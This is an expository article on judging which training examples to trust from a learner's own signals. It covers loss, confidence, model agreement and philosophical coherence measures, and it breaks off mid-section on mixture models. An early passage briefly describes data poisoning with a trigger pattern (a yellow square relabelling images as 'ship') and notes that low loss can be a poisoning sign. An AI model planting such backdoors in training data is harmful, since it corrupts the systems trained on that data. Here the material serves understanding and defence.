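# Internal coherence as a signal for deciding which training data to trust

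## What a learner can measure about its own training data

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from examples. Most commonly, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog", and training adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Large collections of examples nearly always contain mistakes, because annotators get things wrong, sensors fail, web pages repeat falsehoods, and people occasionally plant bad data. Collections written by specialists contain mistakes too. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions for testing language models. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 (in some cases only the accompanying explanation) and left 689 undecided.

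A learner can keep a suspect example, drop it, reweight it so that it counts for less in training, or relabel it, usually with a pseudo-label, the answer the model itself currently favours. Usually nobody has an answer key for the whole dataset, so researchers have tried many ways to make this choice from quantities the learner can compute by itself. How reliable these quantities are depends heavily on the kind of mistake in the data.

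### Kinds of corruption

An annotator sorting photographs into ten classes may accidentally label a dog as any of the nine other classes. Slips like this are independent errors with no common pattern. The standard model for them is symmetric noise. With K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the K − 1 wrong classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With δ = 0.2 and ten classes, any particular wrong label appears on only about 2.2% of the dog photographs.

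Shared errors come from a common rule, source or bias, so they agree with one another. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced such errors by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast of a dog photograph drops, the fur and snout fade but the silhouette remains, and "cat" becomes a plausible label. These errors depend on the individual image. In class-conditional noise, which is simpler, errors depend only on the true class, so that some fixed fraction of all dogs is labeled "cat". Even if each flip is an independent draw, the mislabeled dogs are all labeled "cat", and a learner looking for consistency will find it there. Islam and colleagues found that two popular cleaning methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of the degraded-image datasets in ways that did not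 appear at comparable error rates when the noise came from fallible annotators. The pattern of the errors therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

Poisoned data are examples that someone deliberately altered or inserted to change what the learner does. An attacker might paste a small yellow square onto fifty dog photographs and label them "ship", hoping the trained classifier will label any image with a yellow square a ship.

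A learner can mistake a correctly labelled photograph of a hairless dog for an error if the collection has no other hairless dogs, because the photograph resembles nothing else with its label. If the collection has no class for violins, every available label for a photograph of a violin is wrong, so relabelling cannot help. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists this second case as open-set noise.

### The internal signals

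The most direct signal is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A classifier gives every class a probability, and its cross-entropy loss on an example is

loss = −ln p(stated label).

Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph and outputs dog 0.7, cat 0.2 and frog 0.1. If the stated label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. For "cat" it is 1.61, and for "frog" 2.30. The loss is higher when the label disagrees more with the model's prediction, and small-loss selection keeps the examples with the least disagreement. The same formula works for text. A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, and the average of −ln p over a passage measures how badly the model predicted the passage.

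Confidence ignores the stated label and looks only at the prediction. One measure is the largest probability, here 0.7. Another is entropy, which grows as the prediction spreads out:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80.

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the model is certain and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when it gives three classes equal probability. Entropy is also the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were exactly right, so it is a natural value to compare the actual loss against. A loss of 2.30 is more suspicious on a prediction with entropy 0.80 than on one that is nearly uniform over ten classes, where the entropy is about 2.30.

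A language model can also answer the same question many times, with some randomness in each attempt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measures the agreement between these answers as C, the count of the most frequent answer divided by the number of attempts, so 45 identical answers out of 50 give C = 0.9. Using C to judge data assumes that consistent answers tend to be correct. They do, but the relationship is sometimes weak. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model was wrong on 48% of the questions where C was at least 0.8.

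Agreement between models can also help identify corrupted examples. One can train several models from different random starting points and compare how they rank the examples by loss. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes that most corrupted examples will be hard for nearly all the models, while clean examples near a class boundary will be hard for some and easy for others. Agreement on answers is informative mainly when the models' errors are independent, and often they aren't. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

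Coherence, the degree to which a set of labels, beliefs or answers support or predict one another, is the broadest of the signals and the hardest to define. Its easiest part to compute is contradiction. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) pair up claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made an error, which can be detected without doing the arithmetic. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" has also made an error, but its answers are consistent. In their illustration, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. The other 4 can't be distinguished by consistency from pairs where both models are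 right.

### What would make a signal reliable

Setting a threshold on any of these signals turns it into a filter that flags suspicious examples. The filter's true positive rate is the share of corrupted examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. A signal is reliable for a given kind of corruption if some threshold gives a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. If the two rates are equal at every threshold, the signal carries no information about which examples are corrupted.

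Suppose that a set of 1,000 examples contains 200 corrupted ones, and that a filter keeps 800 examples, of which 720 are clean.

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Corrupted | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 120 of the 200 corrupted examples, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%. Removing the flagged examples reduces contamination from 20% to 10%. Whether this is worth doing depends on which clean examples are lost. Losing 80 ordinary dogs would have little effect on the learner, but if the 80 include every hairless dog in the collection, the learner can no longer learn about hairless dogs from this data.

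The two rates also determine how the filter would perform at other levels of contamination. Among the dropped examples, the odds of corruption equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Here that is 200/800 × 60/10 = 1.5, so 60% of the dropped examples are corrupted. When corruption is rare, the starting odds are low, and even a filter with excellent rates can drop mostly clean examples. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The filter they ran caught 98% of the corrupted images but also flagged 10% of the clean ones, so two out of every three images it removed were clean.

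Images in the hardest fifth of their class made up 53% of the clean images lost. This share depends heavily on how "hard" is defined, ranging from 18% for the hardest tenth to 81% for the hardest three tenths, but each figure is well above chance. Some of this imbalance follows from the design, because the filter used difficulty as one of its inputs.

Chen and colleagues also mixed two kinds of corruption, random wrong labels and images replaced with visual junk. At 40% corruption, one version of their filter removed 94% of the mislabelled images but only 57% of the junk. A single true positive rate for the whole set would have hidden this difference, so researchers who report that a signal works need to specify the kind of corruption it detects.

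Loss can fail to distinguish unfamiliar but correct data from falsehoods. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 20 passages on things it already knew, 20 on discoveries made after its training, and 20 plausible falsehoods. Average loss clearly separated the known passages (1.25) from the rest (about 2.2), but it barely separated discoveries from falsehoods, whose means were only 0.12 standard deviations apart. Choi had written the falsehoods to be hard to tell from discoveries by loss, so cruder ones might have stood out. Still, a high loss showed only that the model had predicted the text badly, which can happen with discoveries as easily as with falsehoods.

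### Calibration

A model's probabilities can be taken at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the labels to which a calibrated model gives probability 0.1, about one in ten are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model is 90% confident on 100 answers and gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

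A badly calibrated model can still rank examples usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Still, when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance). Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and the study didn't test probabilities below 50% because the model chose only conjectures it rated at least that likely to settle.

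A data-cleaning filter set to drop the worst 200 examples needs only a good ranking, but one that must also determine how many to drop needs calibrated probabilities as well. The model's stated probabilities for the conjectures add up to about 54 expected solutions, when there were actually 9. A learner that estimated the contamination in its own training data this way could be just as far off.

External labels can correct much of this. In *BAS* (2026), refitting language models' stated confidence on a labelled validation set cut calibration error from 60–90% to low single digits, and fairly small sets gave most of the gain. But the labels have to be right, and Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse what happens when they are not. If a model gives each patient in a group an 80% chance of disease, and 80% of them have it, the model is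 perfectly calibrated for that group. An annotator who misses a quarter of the true cases, and makes no other mistakes, will mark only 60% as ill, so the model will look 20 points overconfident. Collecting more patients makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it.

Something like this happened when Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On those questions, the measured calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 (on a scale of 100). Some of the drop may be a selection effect, because the auditors used language models' answers as one clue to which questions needed attention.

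### The circularity problem

Every internal signal has a version of this problem, because the model that scores the data was trained on the same data. Suppose that 70% of the low-contrast dog photographs have a wrong label. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model cannot tell these photographs apart and that its probabilities come to match the label frequencies.

Suppose 70% of the low-contrast dog images in a ten-class dataset are mislabeled. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 and each wrong class about 0.08. Correct labels then have a loss of 1.20 and wrong ones 2.55, so a filter that keeps the examples with the lowest loss keeps the correctly labeled ones, even though most of the labels were wrong. If the wrong labels are all "cat", the model gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.30. The loss on the correct labels is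 still 1.20, but the loss on the wrong ones falls to 0.36, so the same filter removes the correctly labeled examples. Retraining on the remaining data makes the error worse, because every low-contrast dog left in it is labeled "cat".

One precaution is to split the data and score each half with a model trained on the other half, so that no model can memorise the labels it will score. This doesn't help with the false cats, because both halves contain them.

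Asking the model to check the data by reasoning has the same problem. In Choi's experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote a chain of questions and answers about each unfamiliar passage, then tested them against what it already knew. Genuine discoveries got through 82% of their chains on average, and falsehoods got through 79%. Choi notes that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will approve errors that fit those beliefs.

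No statistic computed only from the models' verdicts can solve this problem, as Gorbett and colleagues prove for their paired claims. If two models both accept the true claim in a pair and reject the false one, swapping which claim is true would make both models wrong without changing their verdicts. Any statistic computed from those verdicts would therefore be the same in both cases. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations did help to find shared errors, but they were trained on labelled claims.

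Hanada and Futami face the same symmetry with human annotators. If we swap "ill" and "healthy" in all the true labels and adjust each annotator's error rates to match, the annotations are unchanged. To choose between the two labelings, Hanada and Futami assume that at least one designated annotator is more likely to label someone "ill" if they are ill than if they are healthy. This assumption is modest, but it has to come from outside the annotations. Their method also requires annotators' errors to be independent given the true label, which rules out a panel that shares a misconception.

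## When agreement is evidence of truth

Hanada and Futami's method works only if annotators err independently, and philosophers studying coherence found a similar requirement decades earlier. They ask whether agreement among beliefs or reports is a reason to think them true. C. I. Lewis gave the classic example in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Several unreliable witnesses who have not spoken to one another tell the same story. None deserves much trust alone, but their agreement can make the story very probable, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of other stories. Lewis compared accidental agreement on a falsehood to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large lot.

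### Ten suspects

Lewis's argument is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. A witness names the culprit 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random, so the witness names any particular innocent suspect only 0.4/9 ≈ 4.4% of the time. Now a witness names Smith. The odds that Smith did it are the starting odds multiplied by how much likelier this report is if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

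1/9 × 0.6/0.044 = 1/9 × 13.5 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 0.60. A second independent witness who names Smith multiplies the odds by 13.5 again, which gives 20.25, or a probability of about 0.95.

If the second witness simply repeats what the first one said, the second report would match whether or not Smith is guilty, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copied, two matching reports give a probability of 0.87, and if the chance is 50%, they give 0.70. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) likewise holds that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it.

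Witnesses who guess at random name Smith 10% of the time whether he is guilty or not, so however many of them name him, the probability that he is guilty stays the same.

Agreement among independent witnesses can be weak evidence if their mistakes favor the same answer. Suppose each witness is right 60% of the time, and Smith looks so much like a criminal that every mistaken witness names him. Even if the witnesses err independently given who the culprit is, they name Smith 60% of the time when he is guilty and 40% of the time when he is innocent. Each report naming him therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

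| Probability that Smith is guilty | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses, scattered mistakes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| Later witnesses copy the first | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Witnesses guess at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All mistakes name Smith | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Even ten witnesses of the last kind would bring the probability to only about 0.86. The same problem arises with the mislabelled dogs that all carry the label "cat", and with the language models that usually chose the same wrong answer about Colombian law. Someone who counts matching answers and assumes that mistakes will differ from one another will be far too confident.

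### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility before agreement could add to it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). The book is the best-known modern defence of coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs.

A justified belief seems to need a reason, and that reason needs another. The chain must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something that has no reason behind it. BonJour responded to this old problem by arguing that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs. A system is more coherent if it is consistent, its beliefs support one another through many strong inferences, and it contains few isolated parts and unexplained anomalies. Since two incompatible systems can be equally coherent, he also gave a special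 role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as those from perception. He treated these like Lewis's witnesses, arguing that if they are independent, their agreement will eventually leave truth as the only available explanation, even if none of them has any credibility of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the dispute in terms of probability. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. The reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether A is true, learning about one report tells us nothing more about the other:

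P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

Reports E₁ and E₂ have no individual credibility if P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A). It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Each report multiplies the odds of A by 1, so both together leave the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer gave an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related facts. On these assumptions Lewis was right, and BonJour gradually moved away from his original theory.

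Huemer later decided that his refutation was a mistake, partly because he no longer accepted this definition of independence. The definition can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two witnesses both saw the crime clearly, in which case both name the culprit. Otherwise both are protecting the culprit, and each names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One report naming Smith is then worthless, because its probability is 10% if he is guilty and also 90% × 1/9 = 10% if he is innocent. But two reports naming him have a probability of 10% if he is guilty and only 90% × 1/81 ≈ 1.1% if he is innocent, which raises the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to 0.50.

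Two individually worthless reports become useful together, much as BonJour hoped. The proof does not apply because the witnesses are honest or dishonest together, so their reports are not conditionally independent. The result also depends on the liars not coordinating. If they agree beforehand to frame the same innocent suspect, two reports naming an innocent Smith have a probability of 10%, and their agreement is worthless again.

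### Measuring coherence

Lewis called a set of statements "congruent" if each became more probable when the others were assumed true. Olsson gives a counterexample that he and Luc Bovens had used before. In one town, all and only the students like parties, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. Four statements about a suspect, that he is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds, satisfy Lewis's definition because each is certain given one of the others. Yet the first two statements make the last two very unlikely.

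Later philosophers proposed numerical measures instead. Tomoji Shogenji's measure (1999) compares the probability that all the statements are true with what it would be if they were independent:

C_S = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)].

A value of 1 is neutral, and higher values mean that the statements are true together more often than chance would suggest. The Olsson–Glass measure, which Olsson and David Glass each proposed in 2002, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is:

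C_OG = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / P(A₁ or … or Aₙ).

It runs from 0, when the statements cannot all be true, to 1, when they are equivalent. Both are easy to compute for the ten suspects, using pairs of statements like those in Olsson's robbery example.

| What the two witnesses say | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass |
|---|---|---|
| "Smith" and "Smith" | 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 |
| "Smith, Jones or Brown", twice | 0.3 / 0.09 ≈ 3.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 |
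| "Smith, Jones or Brown" and "Smith, Lee or Patel" | 0.1 / 0.09 ≈ 1.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 |

The Olsson–Glass measure gives any complete agreement the maximum score, while Shogenji's measure gives a higher score to agreement on something more specific. Olsson was unsure that intuition could settle which was better, and he later suggested that his measure reflects the extent of the agreement, while Shogenji's reflects how striking it is.

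Neither measure depends on where the statements came from. When two witnesses name Smith, the probability that he is guilty is 0.95 if they are independent, 0.60 if they are copying and 0.10 if they are guessing, but their statements get a Shogenji score of 10 in all three cases.

### Does more coherence mean a higher probability of truth?

A more coherent set of statements is not obviously more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it often isn't. In their detective story, most of the evidence points to Mr Dunnit, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time of the murder. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better but less likely to all be true, because a longer list of claims has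 more ways to be wrong.

Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this argument leaves out the evidence for the added claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. One source says that Tweety is a bird, a second that Tweety cannot fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. We can add numbers by supposing that Tweety is one of 100 animals: 50 dogs, 48 birds that fly, one ostrich and one penguin. Before any reports, the joint probability is 2% for the first two claims and 1% for all three.

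Now suppose each source is ten times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false. An animal's weight then falls by a factor of ten for every claim that is false of it. After the first two reports, the ostrich and the penguin have a combined weight of 2, and the other 98 animals have a combined weight of 9.8, so the two claims are both true with probability 2/11.8 ≈ 0.17. After the third report, the penguin has weight 1, the ostrich has 0.1, and the other animals have a combined weight of 0.98, so all three claims are true with probability 1/2.08 ≈ 0.48. The longer story is more coherent and also more probable, because the third source's evidence outweighs the extra risk of error from adding a claim.

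This rescues coherence from Klein and Warfield's objection, but a more general problem remains. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, considered n statements from equally reliable, independent sources. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the statements are false, and let x be how likely a source is to make its statement when it is false, relative to when it is true. The probability that all the statements are true, given the reports, is

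a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

This is the general form of the Tweety calculation. Bovens and Hartmann applied it to two sets of three statements with the same prior probability of being entirely true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability all true, x = 0.1 | Probability all true, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
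| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the sources are good (x = 0.1), the main risk is that only one statement is false, and the first set has more cases like this. When the sources are poor (x = 0.5), cases with two false statements also become a serious risk, and the second set has many more of them. So the second set is more likely to be true when the sources are good, and the first when they are poor.

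A coherence measure that uses only the probabilities of the statements has to rank the sets the same way in both situations. Whichever set it ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up at least one of four assumptions: that coherence is a property of sets with several statements, that it depends only on their probabilities, that any two sets can be ranked, and that more coherence means more confidence, all else being equal. Bovens and Hartmann think the ranking assumption is the weakest. For some pairs of sets, it may make no sense to call either one more coherent.

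Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005 for two witnesses who make the same statement. He allowed the statement's prior probability to vary and treated the witnesses' reliability as uncertain. For any coherence measure that gives different scores to different cases, he showed how to choose the probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the statement in the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

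Some defenders question what the theorems hold fixed. Holding more fixed makes it easier for a measure to pass, but Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this can end with coherence indicating truth by definition. Others accept a weaker connection. Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* argues that coherence implies an increase in the probability of truth, though the increase may be small. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, proposed a measure that divides the Olsson–Glass overlap by the overlap the statements would have if they were independent. They report that it tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is missing.

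The weaker connection between coherence and truth could be enough for cleaning data. The impossibility results rule out a coherence measure that never ranks a less probable set above a more probable one, but a filter can tolerate some wrong rankings if it is right often enough. Failures of independence are more serious because they can make a filter repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

### Rejecting evidence that lowers coherence

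In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin tested such a filter in a simulation. Their main world is a standard textbook example with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is cloudy, whether a sprinkler is on, whether it rains and whether the grass is wet. A Bayesian network describes how these facts depend on one another. Clouds make rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, and either rain or the sprinkler usually makes the grass wet. The agents know which facts influence which but have to learn the probabilities.

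Each agent starts with probabilities that differ at random from the true ones, by up to 0.05 in the most accurate condition and up to 0.40 in the least accurate. In each of 50 rounds, it observes 100 samples of the world and fits new probabilities to what it has seen. A normal agent always adopts the new probabilities. A coherence agent first finds the most probable state of the world, such as "cloudy, sprinkler off, raining, grass wet", under its old probabilities and under its new ones, and computes how coherent each state is. If the new state is less coherent, the agent keeps its old probabilities. Trpin and Justin used the Shogenji, Olsson–Glass and Hartmann–Trpin measures of coherence, which gave very similar results, and ran each combination of settings 30 times.

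They scored the agents by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a believed distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q).

The KL divergence is the average loss from predicting with the agent's beliefs, q, minus the average loss from predicting with the true probabilities. It is 0 when the beliefs are right. For a fair coin, an agent who thinks heads has probability 0.6 has a KL divergence of 0.02, and one who thinks it has probability 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.51. In the results below, positive numbers mean that the coherence agent ended closer to the truth than the normal agent.

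| Corrupted evidence | Accurate starting beliefs (±0.05) | Poor starting beliefs (±0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 30% | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| Random noise, 5% | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Systematic bias, 30% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Systematic bias, 5% | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Under random noise, each observed value had a fixed chance of flipping between true and false. The filter helped most when noise was heavy and the agent already had accurate beliefs. When noise was light and the starting beliefs were poor, it mostly kept the agent from learning. The pattern was similar after 500 rounds and in a larger network with eight facts, where the biggest gain was 1.43 and the biggest loss was 0.45.

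A normal agent needs protection from random noise because it takes the flipped readings at face value, so the errors don't average out as random errors often do. In the true network, the grass is never wet without rain or the sprinkler. If 30% of all readings flip, the grass will appear wet on about 48% of the days that appear to have neither, and collecting more samples would only bring the agent's estimate closer to this wrong figure.

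Random flips also weaken the connections between the facts, so a coherence filter can detect them. Under the true probabilities, the most probable state has a Shogenji coherence of about 2.9. When the probabilities are fitted to a large sample with 30% of its readings flipped, the same state's coherence falls to about 1.2. An agent that starts near the truth will therefore tend to reject such data.

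To simulate systematic bias, Trpin and Justin gave agents some chance of drawing samples from a second network with altered probabilities. They compare this to a sprinkler company that plays down the role of rain in wetting the grass. In the four-fact world, the filter did not help at any of the 48 combinations of bias and starting accuracy. Its effect ranged from 0.00 to −0.14, and in the eight-fact world the loss reached 0.51.

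In *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, an earlier paper on the same model, Justin and Trpin suggested that biased evidence can form a more coherent picture than the truth does, and that an agent that accepts this picture will then start rejecting true evidence. This can happen, but it cannot fully explain why the filter fails. In the later study, they deliberately made the biased network's most probable state less coherent than the true one, and the filter still failed.

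Part of the reason is probably that the acceptance rule never lets coherence fall. If a bad starting point or an unusual batch of samples makes the world look more coherent to an agent than it is, the agent will reject even an update that would make its beliefs exactly right. Biased data also lack the feature that exposed the random noise, because the altered network still has strong connections between its facts. A coherence measure can't detect that some of those connections have the wrong strength.

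Trpin and Justin go further and call the filter "anti-reliable", meaning that it sometimes lets in misleading evidence and keeps out good evidence. They show one run in which the coherence agent moved away from the truth while a normal agent approached it, but they say this did not happen often. The overall losses only weakly support calling the filter anti-reliable. They depend much more on the starting beliefs than on the amount of bias, and with poor starting beliefs they are about as large as the losses under light random noise. Much of the damage may therefore come from slow learning. A 30% chance of drawing from a slightly altered network also distorts the data less than flipping 30% of all readings, so there was less harm to prevent under bias than under noise. The filter still prevented almost none of the harm from bias.

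Trpin and Justin illustrate both sides of this strategy with episodes from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos travelling from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had moved faster than light. The result was well above the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but many physicists suspected a mistake because it conflicted with relativity. Investigators later traced the anomaly to a faulty fibre-optic cable connection. The neutrino timings had agreed with one another because they shared this error, so having many of them did not protect against it. Relativity, by contrast, had support from many experiments that did not depend on that cable.

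The other episode began with Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got more accurate results, but physicists tended to dismiss those that differed from Millikan's as outliers, and the accepted value took decades to reach the correct one. The experimenters were like witnesses who adjusted their testimony to match the first witness's. Some of their agreement came from this adjustment, so it was weaker evidence for Millikan's value than the same agreement among independent measurements would have been.

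## Finding wrong labels by loss and confidence

The coherence filter in Trpin and Justin's simulation helped most when the agent already had accurate beliefs. A neural network trained on partly mislabelled data often passes through a similar state during training, in which it fits most of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. Methods that look for wrong labels by loss or confidence mostly try to use the network while it is in this state.

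### Patterns first, exceptions later

By 2017 researchers knew that large networks could fit random labels, which raised the possibility that they also learn ordinary data by memorising it. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on data with noise in place of the images or labels. In one experiment they trained a small network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. The network got some real examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while the noise examples differed much less in difficulty. Real examples can be easy because they share patterns with other examples.

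They also randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network memorised the rest.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to how the effects of examples add up during training. Each example pushes the network's parameters in some direction. Pushes from examples that share a pattern reinforce one another, while those from examples with inconsistent labels tend to cancel.

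This can be worked out for cross-entropy loss. An example pushes the score of its stated label up by 1 − p and the score of every other class down by p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that class. Take 100 nearly identical dog photographs, 40 of them mislabelled, and an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. A class that appears on n of the labels gets a total push of

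0.9n − 0.1(100 − n) = n − 10.

"Dog" appears on 60 labels, so its push is +50. If the wrong labels are scattered evenly, each wrong class appears about 4.4 times and gets a push of −5.6, so the first steps move the network away from every wrong label. But if all 40 wrong labels are "cat", that class gets a push of +30, and the network starts learning the error immediately. An attacker's repeated pattern can be even easier to learn, which is why some defences treat unusually low loss as a sign of poisoning.

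Once the network confidently predicts "dog", the correct labels hardly change its weights, and most of the remaining change comes from the wrong labels. A large network can usually find some detail that distinguishes each mislabelled photograph from the others, and it eventually uses these details to memorise the wrong labels.

The same process explains why a learner can mistake the photograph of the hairless dog for a labeling error. No other photograph moves the network's weights in the same direction, so the network fits this one late, and its loss stays high until then.

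### Small-loss selection and Co-Teaching

The simplest version of small-loss selection trains a network on all the data for a few epochs, ranks the examples by loss, and continues training on those with the lowest losses. The ranking has to happen before the network memorises the wrong labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured how much accuracy an ordinary network loses by training for too long on CIFAR-10 with random label noise in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019).

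| Label noise | Accuracy at the best epoch | Accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 55.9% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Finding the best epoch this way takes held-out images with correct labels, which a learner may not have.

Small-loss selection can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the network keeps a mislabelled example, it trains on that example, the loss falls, and the network becomes more likely to keep it next time. Co-Teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Co-teaching*, tries to break this loop with two networks that start from different random parameters. Both networks compute their losses on the same small batch of images. Each selects the images with the lowest losses, and then each trains on the images that the other selected. The share of the batch they keep in epoch T is

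R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the share of wrong labels. At 50% noise, the networks keep about 95% of each batch after one epoch, 75% after five and 50% from the tenth onwards. They drop little at first because they have not yet had time to memorise much.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% of labels flipped at random, Co-Teaching reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. A related method that uses only one network to select small-loss examples reached 71.1%, so most of the gain probably came from the selection. The second network seemed to matter more when Han and colleagues changed 45% of the labels in each class to one other class. With those labels, Co-Teaching reached 72.6%, the single-network method 58.1% and ordinary training 49.5%.

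The two networks have different starting points, which makes some of their mistakes independent. But they learn from the same labels, so both are likely to pick up any false pattern that is easy to learn.

Han and colleagues also gave the method the true noise rate. They tried other values on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, under the 45% class-to-class noise. Accuracy was 87.6% when the networks dropped the true proportion of examples and 66.7% when they dropped half as many. Dropping 1.25 times the true proportion raised accuracy to 97.9%, but dropping 1.5 times reduced it to 69.5%. A method that has to estimate the noise rate could easily miss the range that works well.

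### Fitting a mixture to the losses

Arazo and colleagues tried to estimate the split from the losses themselves. Early in training, a histogram of the losses often has two humps, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels. Their method fits a curve to each hump and then computes the probability that an example with loss ℓ belongs to the high one:

P(wrong | ℓ) = λ₂f₂(ℓ) / [λ₁f₁(ℓ) + λ₂f₂(ℓ)].

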